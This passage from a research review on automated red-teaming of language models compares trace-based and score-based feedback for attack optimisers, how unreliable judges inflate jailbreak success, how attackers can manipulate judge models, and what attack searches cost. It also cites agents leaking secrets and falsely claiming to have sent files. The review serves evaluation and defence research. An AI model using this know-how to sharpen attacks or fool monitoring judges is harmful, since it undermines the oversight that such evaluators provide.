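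The optimiser in this study had a written guide to each kind of task, with suggested strategies and common failures from earlier runs, so that it would not have to rediscover these lessons in the traces. This may be why the traces added so little. The search also used only one model, while the study tested the finished harnesses on twelve, so lessons from the traces that were specific to that model would have been partly lost.

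### Explanations that add knowledge

Interpreting the feedback clearly helped in one study. In *Improving Parallel Program Performance with LLM Optimizers via Agent-System Interfaces*, Wei, Nie and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write mappers, pieces of code that decide which processor runs each part of a program and where its data is stored. A good mapper can make a program many times faster. The raw feedback after each attempt was an error message or a running time, and a simple program added an explanation of the error and a suggestion.

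One error message reported only that a "stride", the spacing of data in memory, did not match the expected value. The added explanation was that the memory layout was wrong, and the suggestion was to change the layout or move tasks to a different type of processor. After a successful run, the raw feedback was only a time, such as 0.03 seconds, and the suggestion was to move more tasks to the graphics processors. The program selected these explanations and suggestions by keyword, but they contained experts' knowledge, for example that most tasks run faster on graphics processors.

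On the three programs used for this test, the optimiser did best with the raw output, explanations and suggestions together. It did worse with every reduced version of the feedback, and worst with none. This result is compatible with the one in *Meta-Harness*, because the explanations here were added to the raw output, whereas the summaries in *Meta-Harness* replaced the traces. An expert's explanation can be a useful addition to a cryptic error message even if a short summary is a poor substitute for a long trace.

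Wei and colleagues also compared their system with OpenTuner, an older tool whose only feedback is running times and a penalty for failed runs. After ten attempts, GPT-4o's mappers were 3.8 times as fast as OpenTuner's after 1,000. This comparison is weaker evidence about feedback, because GPT-4o's training had already covered a great deal of programming.

*GEPA* (2025), by Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, similarly compares written reflection with learning from scores. GEPA runs a system a few times, has a language model read the traces and write down what went wrong, and then revises the system's prompt. In the latest version of the paper, it outperformed GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method described earlier, by 6 percent on average over six tasks and by up to 20 percent, while using up to 35 times fewer runs. GRPO receives one number for a whole run, while GEPA can identify several distinct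 mistakes from a single trace. But GRPO changes a model's weights and GEPA changes only its prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback.

GEPA did much worse as a rival method in *Meta-Harness*, where its median candidate scored 32.6 percent and its best 40.2 percent, both below the results of independent attempts. Lee and colleagues estimate that one evaluation produces about 8,000 tokens of feedback in the largest setting in the GEPA paper, and up to ten million in theirs. But GEPA was designed to revise prompts, and this test required rewriting whole programs.

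### Getting a long trace to the optimiser

A trace is useful only if the optimiser can find the relevant part. In *AT-AT* (Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent searched files of past customer-service conversations and could then edit the descriptions and code of the customer-service agent's tools to improve them. One variant had no coding agent and could not search files. It received only the first 4,000 characters of each failed conversation, along with up to three successful ones, and had to write all its changes in a single response. Another variant received no traces. The table gives the share of new tasks completed, with 30 runs per task.

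| Tools | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.2% | 77.0% | 29.5% |
| Improved by the full system | 59.2% | 74.7% | 36.8% |
| Improved without file search | 52.5% | 74.9% | 30.5% |
| Improved without traces | 50.3% | 75.4% | 30.4% |

In Telecom, truncated traces were no more useful than no traces. Many conversations probably went wrong after the cut-off, and the optimiser saw mostly routine exchanges. But the variant also lost the ability to work in several steps, so the result could be due to that loss or to the missing text. The test also doesn't compare traces with summaries. A comparison with ToolObserver, a rival method that extracts patterns from batches of traces and merges them, comes closer to doing so. ToolObserver completed 55.8 percent of Airline tasks and 31.7 percent of Telecom tasks, fewer than the full system in both.

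Only the full system's gain in Telecom was statistically significant. Every method made the Retail tools slightly worse. In a separate experiment with five different customer-service models, the revised tools lowered the Telecom average from 41.4 to 40.7 percent. The evidence that file search helps therefore comes from only a few settings.

### What a summary can lose and what it can add

An experiment in *Trace is the Next AutoDiff* (Cheng, Nie and Swaminathan, 2024) shows why a trace can be much more useful than a verdict. The paper's optimiser, built using GPT-4, receives a record of each step in a computation and the value it produced. In an example adapted from the paper, the optimiser controls x, which starts at −1. The program computes a = −2x = 2 and then z = a(a + 1) = 6. The feedback is that z should be larger. The optimiser can't tell from this feedback alone whether to raise or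 lower x, but it can see from the trace that increasing a increases z, and that lowering x increases a. Changing x to −2 gives z = 20.

On 30 random problems of this kind, the optimiser with the trace matched Adam, a standard gradient-based method, while the version without the trace did poorly. Cheng and colleagues then had the optimiser write control code for a simulated robot arm. Without the trace, the optimiser was again much less successful and less stable.

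Information theory puts a limit on what a summary can preserve. Let C be the cause of a failure, T the trace and S a summary written from the trace alone. The information that S carries about C cannot exceed the information in T:

I(C; S) ≤ I(C; T)

The limit changes if the writer also has outside knowledge K, because then

I(C; S) ≤ I(C; T, K)

and the right-hand side can be larger than I(C; T). The suggestions in the program-mapping study drew on such knowledge. The summaries in *Meta-Harness* came from a language model that probably knew nothing about the tasks that the optimiser didn't, so they could only pass on part of what was in the traces.

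The loss matters most when the summary's writer can't predict what the optimiser will need. In Run B of the email example, a summary might record that the mail tool accepts only internal recipients, but it would probably leave out that the agent had also read the company's list of approved contacts. The attacker would need that detail if it later wanted to find an address the tool accepts. Summaries also make runs harder to compare, because they may omit a detail that looks trivial in one trace but is common to ten failures.

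The limit applies only to how much information a summary contains. A weak model may still learn more from one correct sentence than from a million-token trace. Interpretation is therefore most useful when the trace is hard to understand, when the optimiser is weak or has little room in its context, or when the interpreter has information the optimiser lacks. A strong coding agent that can search the files needs it less. Keeping the traces available alongside any explanation avoids most of the trade-off, because the optimiser can check the explanation and look up what it omits.

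### Do the results carry over to red-teaming?

AutoRISE is the closest match to *Meta-Harness* in red-teaming, since its coding agent also has thousands of saved attempts to search. The *Meta-Harness* results are less relevant to PAIR, whose short conversations leave little to search. Full traces should help attacks on agents more than attacks on chatbots, because the cause of a failure may lie many steps before the end of an agent's trace.

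Success is much rarer in red-teaming, which makes scores even less useful. When a harness classifies 35 percent of examples correctly, each verdict provides about 0.93 bits of information, over ten times as much as a verdict on attacks that succeed 1 percent of the time. If scores gave the optimiser no advantage over independent attempts on text classification, binary scores are unlikely to help an attacker much against a strong target.

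Traces are also less useful in red-teaming than in text classification. A misclassified text shows which wrong label the model chose, and the same harness usually classifies other texts correctly, so the optimiser can compare failures with successes. An attacker may have hundreds of nearly identical refusals and no success to compare them with. T-MAP partly avoided this problem by including a successful attack alongside the failed one in its diagnosis step.

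Failure was also common in the program-mapping study, where 74 of 90 randomly generated mappers stopped with an error. Feedback in words still helped, because different mistakes produced different errors and each error pointed to something the optimiser could change. A tool error in an agent's trace can likewise show an attacker what to change, but a standard refusal usually can't, even with an explanation attached, unless the interpreter knows something about how the target decides.

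In red-teaming, it is hard to learn how an input affects the result. The traces in the 2024 experiments showed this, so the optimiser could work out how to change the input. An agent's trace shows what the agent did but not how a particular phrase led it to do so. The target is also less predictable than a mapper, which Wei and colleagues made run at the same speed every time. Even with cooperative customer-service agents and 30 runs per task, Ravichandran and colleagues could not distinguish a seven-point gain on the Airline tasks from chance (p = 0.23). Researchers who run each red-teaming attack only once or twice could easily mistake noise for the effect of better feedback. Developers may also train the target against the attacks that the search finds, so a correct diagnosis can become outdated.

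An attacker model may refuse to act on feedback. In the self-criticism experiments by Kang and colleagues, targets gave useful diagnoses but often would not write the next attack. Traces could cause more refusals than scores because they show the attacker harmful material. No study described here measured this, and an experiment comparing scores with traces would need to count the attacker's refusals separately. Changing the attacker model might help. When Mukherjee and Tanjim replaced Claude with two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1, the searches worked about as well on three kinds of task, but that test did not vary the feedback or involve attacks.

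Ordinary tasks also make an optimiser's wrong diagnoses easier to detect. In *Meta-Harness*, each text to be classified has a known label, so if the coding agent misreads a trace, its next harness will usually classify fewer texts correctly and score lower. In a red-teaming loop, a judge may give a high score to an attack that achieved nothing, and the attacker then keeps both the attack and the wrong diagnosis behind it.

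## What happens when the evaluator is wrong?

An evaluator can miss a successful attack or flag a failed attack as a success (a false positive). When real successes are rare, false positives do more damage.

Suppose that 1 percent of attempts succeed. The evaluator flags 90 percent of the successes, but also 2 percent of the failures. In 10,000 attempts, it flags 90 of the 100 successes and 198 of the 9,900 failures. Only 90 of the 288 flagged attempts, about 31 percent, are real. This share is the evaluator's precision:

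precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of attempts that succeed, s is the share of successes that the evaluator flags, and f is the share of failures that it flags. Precision depends on the target as well as the evaluator. If half of all attempts succeeded, the same evaluator would have a precision of 98 percent.

A search magnifies the problem because it makes many attempts and acts on those that score highest. The chance of at least one false success in 100 attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.0198)¹⁰⁰, or about 86 percent. A search that stops at the first flagged attempt would stop after 35 attempts on average, and 69 percent of the time it would stop on a failed attack. Missed successes do much less harm in this example. The evaluator misses one success in ten, which raises the average number of attempts needed to find and flag a real success from 100 to 111.

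When a search builds on earlier attempts, a false success also affects later ones. It can push an attack that nearly worked out of an archive. Under GRPO, the training method described earlier, one false success among eleven failures gets the same advantage as a real one would. At the rates above, about 21 percent of groups of twelve would contain a false success and only 10 percent would contain a real success that the evaluator flagged, so the attacker would learn from the evaluator's mistakes about twice as often as from attacks that worked.

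### Errors that a search can exploit

This calculation treats false positives as random, but an evaluator's mistakes usually follow a pattern. A judge might mistake any long, detailed reply on a dangerous subject for a harmful one. An attacker that discovers such a pattern can produce false successes far more often than 2 percent of the time.

Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, looked for this effect in five attacks on four open models. The attacks included PAIR, GCG and a version of best-of-N that made up to 10,000 attempts per request. A judge model first flagged replies as harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of the flagged replies. They considered only 1,437 of them, or 22 percent, to be harmful, even though partial compliance counted and the information did not have to be correct. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless replies the wrong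 way round, but it also reports that labels became rarer from the least to the most harmful grade, which fits the counts.)

In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest attack success rate (ASR), here the share of requests with at least one flagged reply, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for precision. Its many attempts gave the judge many chances to make a mistake. For several of the attacks that refine a prompt step by step, the replies did not become clearly more harmful as the search went on.

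The team also tested four other judges on a subset of these replies, half of which were harmful, and the judges did little better than chance. The first judge had already removed the plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so judges may do better on ordinary replies. But the result suggests that once one judge has flagged a reply, another judge's opinion may add little.

An unreliable judge can still guide a search usefully. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) describes an attacker trained on a judge's verdicts, and its human evaluation found many false positives. Correcting for these removed some of the apparent gain, but the trained attacker still drew harmful replies for clearly more requests than the method it started from.

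Text can also manipulate a judge directly. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 kinds of attack to try to raise the scores of deliberately poor answers to translation, coding and knowledge tasks. Two of these were PAIR and TAP, aimed at a judge instead of a chat model. Several attacks worked across many tasks and judges. Robustness varied greatly with the judge model and the wording of its instructions, and was not consistently higher in reasoning models. None of the eight defences was best overall, and the one that reduced manipulation most also made the judge much less useful on honest answers.

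The study did not test judgements of harm. In red-teaming, the attacker also has less direct control over what the judge reads, because the target writes the reply. However, many judges read the attacker's prompt too, so the attacker can try to influence them directly.

### Different verdicts on the same replies

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of evaluator matters when nothing else changes. Of the 76 red-teaming papers they first reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to an existing model.

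The researchers then ran two attacks on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two older open models, using 520 harmful requests. They applied eight evaluators from the reviewed papers to the same replies, and one researcher labelled all 1,040 replies to the GCG attack by hand. By these labels, GCG succeeded on 4.2 percent of requests against Llama-2 and 5.0 percent against Llama-3, or 48 successes in total. The table compares the evaluators with the labels. Kappa measures agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts.

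| Evaluator | ASR, Llama-2 | ASR, Llama-3 | Kappa | Successes missed | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 0.69 | 7 | 27 | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 0.79 | 3 | 20 | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.65 | 21 | 6 | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 0.21 | 35 | 45 | 22% |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.65 | 16 | 16 | 67% |
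| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 0.76 | 10 | 12 | 76% |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.71 | 7 | 24 | 63% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 0.81 | 9 | 8 | 83% |

An ASR can be accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong. GPT-4o, given a scale but no criteria, missed 16 successes and marked 16 failures as successes, so its ASR matched the human figure exactly. Those errors would be acceptable in a report of the average, but a search that built on the attempts marked as successes would be using a failed attempt one time in three.

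Llama Guard 3 is close to the evaluator in the opening example. It flagged 94 percent of the successes and 2.0 percent of the failures. Its precision reached 69 percent because nearly 5 percent of attempts succeeded. If only 1 percent had succeeded, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 32 percent. At that success rate, even the best evaluator in the table would have a precision of only about 50 percent.

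Human labels showed little difference in vulnerability between Llama-2 and Llama-3, but two automated evaluators would have led to opposite conclusions. The HarmBench classifier rated Llama-2 as more vulnerable, largely because it missed 14 successful attacks on Llama-3 that requested misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation, which evaluates the reply without the request, rated Llama-3 as more vulnerable, mainly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

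The cutoff that turns a graded score into a verdict can also change the results. When Wan and colleagues counted harm scores of 3 or more out of 5 as successes, the judge's ASR was 4.6 percent. When they counted only the maximum score, as some of the reviewed papers do, it fell to 1.3 percent, and kappa fell from 0.65 to 0.31. For another judge, which graded from 0 to 10, the cutoff made little difference because nearly all its scores were at the ends of the scale.

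These precision figures depend on one annotator's idea of harm. For requests about weapons or hacking, a reply that gave steps counted as harmful even if the steps would not work. For fake news, the text had to be able to cause harm, so an obvious joke did not count. Large differences between attacks are more robust. All eight evaluators ranked the second attack, which alters the model's internals to suppress refusals, far above GCG, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 points.

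### How unstable are vulnerability scanners?

Many organisations use ready-made scanners, which send a large collection of attack prompts to a model and report an ASR (the share of attempts that succeed) for each category. In *When Scanners Lie* (2026), Erez, Hofman and colleagues tested the evaluators in Garak, a popular open-source scanner. Most of these are simple rules, such as searches for particular phrases. They ran 25 categories of attack on three models, then had Grok-4.1 judge the same replies. Garak's evaluators and Grok-4.1 disagreed on more than 5 percent of replies in 22 categories, and on more than half in six. They disagreed on 97 percent in a category that tests whether the model goes along with false claims.

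Disagreement does not show which evaluator is right, so Erez and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a verifier to judge every reply in the 22 unstable categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. Garak's own evaluators agreed with the verifier on 72 percent of replies, and Grok-4.1 agreed with it on 89 percent. They propose replacing a rule with a language-model judge only where the judge agrees with the verifier more often. In four categories the rules agreed with the verifier more often, and replacing 17 of the 22 evaluators gave slightly higher agreement than replacing all of them.

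The 89 percent measures agreement with another language model, which could make the same mistakes as Grok, so the researchers checked this verifier against human labels for 200 replies. It agreed with the labels on 93 percent, with ten false positives and four missed successes. This supports using it as a reference, although it also tended to count too many successes.

Erez and colleagues report that the choice of evaluator could move a category's ASR by up to 33 percent in either direction. They calculate this range by adding and subtracting the share of replies on which Grok and the verifier disagreed. The range is a worst case, since false positives and missed successes partly cancel out in the average. However, each error would still mislead a search that selects individual attacks.

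### What StrongREJECT measured

Some evaluators disagree because their instructions define success differently. In the influential rubric from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), for example, a judge model marks whether the reply explicitly refuses and rates how convincing and how specific it is, each from 1 to 5. The judge should give the higher score when unsure between two. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) still uses these three criteria.

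Grading replies on refusal, convincingness and specificity works better than searching for refusal phrases, because a vague or useless reply scores low even if it contains no refusal. But none of these criteria measures whether the reply helps anyone do harm. If a user asks how to launder money and the model explains in detail how banks catch people who try, the reply could score highly without helping the user, because it contains no refusal and is convincing and specific.

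Gautam and colleagues encountered this problem when they built AutoRISE, in which a coding agent rewrites an attack program. They had their three judges apply the StrongREJECT rubric to 1,100 human-labeled replies from three existing collections. On average, the judges caught 90.6 percent of the harmful replies, but their precision was only 66.5 percent. The researchers then wrote a rubric that asks whether the reply gives usable instructions for wrongdoing or otherwise makes harm easier. Precision rose to 91.3 percent, while the share of harmful replies caught fell to 86.0 percent. The mean F1 score, which combines the two measures, rose from 74.5 to 88.2.

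Missing some successes in exchange for fewer false ones is probably a good trade-off for a search, because a missed success leads to some extra attempts, while a false one can change the direction of the search. However, the test does not show how accurate the judges were during AutoRISE's own runs, because the labelled replies came from elsewhere and included a much higher share of harmful ones. The published figures imply that about half the replies in the two larger collections were harmful, and that the judges flagged about 3.6 percent of the harmless ones.

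When AutoRISE ran against the harder targets, the judges flagged only 5.1 percent of attempts as successful. If they had wrongly flagged 3.6 percent of the failures there too, about 70 percent of the reported successes would have been false. The true share is probably lower, since most failed attempts against these targets were presumably refusals, which are easier to judge than a benchmark's borderline cases. But a high F1 score on a balanced collection does not rule out a large error when successes are rare.

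### Credit for the wrong violation

A judge may correctly detect a failure and still reward the attacker for the wrong thing. In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) study this problem at an Australian bank. They train an attacker against the guardrails of financial-services models and reward it based on how far each reply complies with a chosen policy. In their illustration, the attacker's goal is to get a cake recipe, but the target gives away a customer's email address and phone number. The leak is serious, but rewarding the attacker for it reinforces its approach to the original goal as if that approach had worked.

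Liu and colleagues searched the records of their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, for successes whose written reasons suggested such a mismatch. One researcher reviewed 274 cases and found that the attack had missed its goal in all of them. TypeSafe Jev, a smaller model built for making decisions, rejected 223 of the 274. But in a larger set, it accepted only 66.5 percent of the successes that Opus had recorded. Some of those successes may also have been false, so the test doesn't show how many real ones Jev would discard. Because the 274 cases came from a search for errors, they don't show how common such errors are.

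In one of the study's tasks, the attacker must write a text containing a particular piece of personal information in a form that a detector will miss. If the attacker leaves the information out, the detector finds nothing, and a naive reward counts this as a success. The system therefore gives credit only if the prescribed value is present. An exact text match rejects some disguised values that a reader could recover, so the team compared more flexible checks. On 800 texts by the attacker, one of these checks, Jev, missed 3.0 percent of the values that were present and wrongly reported 2.5 percent of the absent ones as present.

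An empty reply or an unreadable verdict counts as full compliance by the target, so a technical fault cannot look like a successful attack. The program also leaves that attempt out of the training update. The update adds 0.1 to the standard deviation before dividing by it, which keeps small inconsistencies in the scores from producing large advantages. In the earlier example of eleven scores of 0.10 and one of 0.11, this lowers the highest advantage from 3.3 to about 0.09. A confident false success still receives a large advantage.

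These precautions are sensible, but Liu and colleagues tested the alternative judges and presence checks only on recorded examples. They did not compare an attacker trained with these precautions to one trained without them, so it is unknown how much they would improve the attacks.

### Can a trace correct a bad score?

In the email example, suppose the mail tool rejects the outside address but the agent claims in its final message that it sent the file. A judge that reads only this message would probably record a success. The trace contains the tool's error, so an attacker with access to the trace could notice the mistake.

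Noticing the evaluator's error may not be enough, because selection can still reward the false success. In AutoRISE, the agent reads individual replies, but the program uses only the score to decide whether to keep an edit. Suppose a new technique produces harmless replies that the judges flag as harmful. The score rises, and the program keeps the technique. If the agent later recognises the error and removes the technique, the score falls, and the program restores it. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. An attacker may read a trace before its next attempt, but if the score determines the reward, training still favours the attempts that fooled the judge.

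Detailed feedback may even make a judge easier to exploit. The judge's written reasons can show an attacker what the judge looks for, and an attacker told to maximise the score can do so without causing real harm. None of the studies described here compares how often attackers exploit a judge with and without access to its reasons.

A trace offers more protection if it can be used to overrule the score. Mao and colleagues' system for attacking coding agents confirms an explanation only if the target did what the explanation predicted. When the researchers accepted the judge's verdict without this check, the success rate on new tasks fell by about 13 points. The model that reads the trace can also make mistakes, but it is usually easier to tell whether a particular action occurred than whether a whole run was harmful.

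Liu and colleagues found the 274 errors at the bank through the judge's written reasons. Those reasons contained evidence of a mismatch that the score sent to the attacker did not reflect. This is another sign that detailed records can reveal errors that a score does not show.

### Separate evaluators and panels of judges

One remedy is to use one evaluator during the search and another to report the results. Alotaibi and Ahmed, who studied evolutionary attacks, argue that a judge's position in the search matters more than ordinary disagreement between judges. A search keeps whatever its judge accepts, so that judge's mistakes are overrepresented among the final attacks. Two other judges reproduced the 100 percent attack success rate reported by the study's own judge. The researchers still treat the rate of false successes as unknown, because rechecking can find errors but can't set an upper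 limit on how many remain if the judges share blind spots.

A second evaluator helps more when its mistakes are independent of the first's. In the opening example, 31 percent of flagged attempts were real. If a second evaluator with the same error rates reviews those attempts and its mistakes are independent, 95 percent of the attempts that both flag will be real. If it repeats half of the first evaluator's false positives, only 45 percent will be.

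Language-model judges seem to share mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found types of request on which their judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. When all but one of the judges had misclassified a reply, the remaining judge's accuracy fell far below chance. If errors were independent, it should have been as accurate on these replies as on others. *Into the Gray Zone* (2026), which presents a jailbreak method that uses scholarly language, reports that its judges agreed strongly with one another but all gave a higher attack success rate than human evaluators did. The excess was 25 percent for GPT-5 and 15 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

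A majority vote therefore removes some individual errors but not the shared ones. It can also be less accurate than the best single judge. When Erez and colleagues combined three judges, the majority agreed with their verifier on 88.1 percent of replies, slightly less than Grok-4.1 did alone. AutoRISE uses judges from three companies to try to reduce shared errors, which is a reasonable precaution. But the same three judges had a precision of only 66.5 percent with the StrongREJECT rubric, so the improvement came from changing the question put to the judges, not from adding judges.

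### Human audits

People can check a sample of the verdicts. In *SynChain* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate computers, reviewers assessed 100 traces without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample did not depend on whether the attacks had succeeded, so it could reveal missed successes as well as false ones. The reviewers agreed with the judge on 96, and the other four were false positives.

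The agreement figures imply that either 32 or 64 of the 100 attacks had really succeeded, so the four false positives came from 68 or 36 failures, a false positive rate of 6 or 11 percent. That rate barely affects the result when so many attacks succeed, but if only 1 percent succeeded, most of the reported successes would be false.

When success is rare, a purely random sample wastes effort on obvious failures. It is more efficient to label many flagged attempts and a smaller number of unflagged ones. If people confirm a share q of the flagged replies, the formula used in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* gives a corrected ASR per goal:

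corrected ASR = (1/B) Σ [1 − (1 − q)^K]

Here B is the number of goals, K is the number of flagged replies for each goal, and the sum runs over all goals. With q = 0.31, a goal with one flagged reply counts as 0.31 of a success and a goal with five counts as 0.84. Schwinn and colleagues therefore advise collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. But if the five replies are variations on the same false success, the formula will overestimate the number of successes.

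Researchers cannot use an audit of one set of attacks to correct the results of another with much confidence, because the evaluator's error rates may differ between them. Suppose that an evaluator flags 2.88 percent of attempts and detects 90 percent of real successes. If it wrongly flags 2.0 percent of failures, the true success rate is 1.0 percent. If it wrongly flags 2.5 percent, the true rate is only about 0.4 percent. Since a small change in the false-positive rate can more than halve the estimate, researchers should draw the audit sample from the same search whose results they report.

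### Checking what happened

For agents, an evaluator can often check the result directly instead of judging a description of it. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests commercial and open-source red-teaming tools on ten existing agent applications, using 46 attack scenarios. Each scenario has its own program that decides whether an attack succeeded. To test for a leak, for example, the program searches outgoing messages for the protected data. It reads the application's records through an administrative connection that the attacker can't use and compares them with a record from before the attack. It also ignores the red-teaming tool's own report of success.

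Such checks are hard to fool with persuasive text, but they detect only what their designers specified. In one GreyZone test, the attacker tried to make a coding agent reveal a secret key. The agent refused but gave the key's length and part of its hash, a code calculated from the key. The program checked for the key itself, so it correctly recorded the attack as a failure, although the agent had disclosed more than it needed to. State checks also help little with chatbots, where the harm is in the text and someone still has to judge it.

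Zhou and colleagues recommend pairing each outcome check, which establishes whether the violation happened, with the trace, which shows how. In their other test, an agent first refused to share a confidential memo, then accepted the attacker's unsupported claim to have permission and obtained the memo from a second agent. The program found the protected details in the group chat, confirming the leak. The trace showed that the first agent had never verified the permission and had not mentioned the dispute to the second. A developer would need this information to fix the problem, and an attacker could use it to plan another attempt.

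The recommendation to pair confirmed outcomes with traces is well reasoned, but its only evidence is two runs of one tool. Pairing them also helps only if the search treats them differently. Suppose the confirmed outcome decides which attacks to keep, and the trace only informs the next attempt. Misreading the trace can then waste queries, but it cannot cause a failed attack to be recorded as a success.

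## What do scores and traces cost, and which would a real attacker see?

Reading a trace takes tokens and time, so it is worth doing only if it saves enough attempts. Most of the studies described so far count little besides runs of the target. An attacker that reasons at length between attempts looks efficient by that measure, which leaves out the tokens and time its reasoning takes.

Suppose that one run of the target costs q, and that having the attacker read the run's trace costs r. A search that uses only scores needs Nₛ runs to find a working attack, and a search that reads traces needs Nₜ. Reading traces is cheaper if Nₜ(q + r) is less than Nₛq, which means that

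Nₛ / Nₜ > 1 + r/q

If a run costs q = 10 cents and reading its trace costs r = 5 cents, traces save money only if they cut the number of runs by a factor of more than 1.5, for example from 30 to 19. Both searches usually also pay an evaluator for each run. If the evaluator costs e per run, the break-even factor becomes 1 + r/(q + e), because each avoided run also saves an evaluation. At 5 cents per evaluation, it falls from 1.5 to 1.33. Saving evaluations can matter, since judges accounted for more than half of AutoRISE's reported cost.

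Reading a trace adds relatively little to the cost of a long agent run, because the agent normally processes its whole history again before each step. If an agent takes 20 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, it processes 210,000 tokens in total, while the attacker processes only 20,000 to read the finished trace. At the same price per token, the break-even factor is only about 1.1. The real factor will often be higher, because discounts for repeated text make the agent's run cheaper and lengthy reasoning makes the attacker more expensive.

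The cost rises much further if the attacker rereads every earlier trace before each attempt. By the twentieth attempt, it will have read 190 traces, counting repeats. At 5 cents each, these readings add $9.50 to the $2.00 spent on runs. A search using only scores could make 115 runs for the same $11.50. Searching saved files avoids most of this expense. In *Meta-Harness*, one evaluation could produce ten million tokens, so reading everything was impossible.

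### Tokens, money and time

*Learning to Coordinate* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) counts every token a search uses. In its system, several language-model agents plan, write and review each attempt. After the target answers, a trained controller model can rewrite the agents' instructions, change which agent receives whose work, or change nothing. The controller reads the target's reply, the verdict, and records of what each agent received and produced.

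The team tested it on 159 HarmBench requests, with three searches per request and up to 8 million tokens per search. In the main set-up, Mixtral-8x7B attacked Llama-3.1-70B. The team compared it with automated systems including PAIR, AgenticRed, AutoRedTeamer and EvoSynth. The success rate below is the share of searches that found a successful attack, and the tokens per success are calculated from the published averages.

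| Method | Searches that succeeded | Target requests | Tokens per search | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 68.5% | 18.4 | 2.45 million | 3.58 million |
| AutoRedTeamer | 79.0% | 13.8 | 3.85 million | 4.87 million |
| AgenticRed | 82.5% | 11.5 | 5.60 million | 6.79 million |
| EvoSynth | 83.1% | 10.8 | 5.20 million | 6.26 million |
| Xing and colleagues | 84.5% | 7.6 | 3.35 million | 3.96 million |

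PAIR made the most target requests but used the fewest tokens, both per search and per success. Its successes were probably on easier requests, though. PAIR did not reach a 75 percent success rate at any token allowance, while the new system did so with 2.40 million tokens per search and AutoRedTeamer with 3.30 million. PAIR's attacker also used about 117,000 tokens per target request, which is puzzling because PAIR as originally published keeps only a short conversation. The paper doesn't explain this, so the absolute token counts call for some caution.

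In one ablation, Xing and colleagues trained and ran the controller without the records of the agents' work, but still gave it the target's reply and the verdict.

| Controller's feedback | Searches that succeeded | Target requests | Tokens per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply, verdict and work records | 84.5% | 7.6 | 3.35 million |
| Reply and verdict | 81.5% | 10.5 | 4.40 million |

The records cut target requests by a factor of 1.38 and raised the tokens used per request by only about 5 percent, so they easily passed the break-even test. But they describe the attacker's own teamwork rather than the inside of the target. An attacker can evidently save tokens by seeing where its own process went wrong. The paper gives no margins of error, and the three-point difference in success could be chance.

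Development can also use more tokens than the search saves. Building the new system took 12.4 billion tokens, compared with 6.8 billion for AutoRedTeamer. The new system saves half a million tokens per search, so making up the difference would take 11,200 searches. EvoSynth took more tokens than the new system both to develop and to run.

Other papers from 2026 also find that methods can rank differently by success rate and by token use. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which reproduces published jailbreaks in a common framework, finds that PAIR succeeds often but uses far more tokens than some methods with competitive success rates. The attack in *ATTCK-R* (2026) averages 53,200 tokens per conversation. It succeeded more often than its rivals but used the most tokens per success. X-Teaming, one of those rivals, used about 46,400.

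A binary score costs almost nothing to use when the attacker only has to choose among known attacks. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) compares ways of ordering 30 published jailbreaks, with up to five attempts per harmful request. One method keeps a running estimate of each jailbreak's success rate and updates it after every verdict. A second also asks a language model which jailbreaks suit the request. On GPT-5.2, the first method broke 77.6 percent of requests with about 2,400 tokens each, and the second broke 79.8 percent with about 14,300. When the Llama Guard classifier was added to the target, the language model's advice helped more, raising the share from 25.4 to 34.6 percent for about twice the tokens. Around 90 percent of the text sent to the language model came from a cache, so the methods differed less in cost than in tokens. The language model received descriptions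 of the attacks, not traces of earlier failures.

Prices can reverse a comparison based on tokens. In the *Learning to Coordinate* experiment, the target used only 3 percent of the new system's tokens. In *AMT-X* (2026), which tested six models through paid interfaces, an average attack cost 6.7 cents, with 4.6 cents spent on the targets and 2.0 on the attacker. Even if all of the attacker's 2.0 cents had been spent on reading replies, the break-even factor would have been only 1.43.

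Damianakis and Psounis compared attackers by computing time. PIMiner, which they compared with AutoPI, reads the previous trace and a long library of strategies before each attempt. Its average output grew from 2,500 to 11,500 tokens per attempt. Including the target's run, each attempt took about 14.4 GPU-seconds, compared with 0.6 for AutoPI, so PIMiner would use less computing time only if it succeeded in fewer than a 24th as many attempts. On Qwen3.6-35B, PIMiner broke 57.3 percent of scenarios with 32 attempts each. A version of AutoPI that keeps reworking one stock attack broke 68.2 percent with up to 601 attempts each, using three quarters of PIMiner's computing time.

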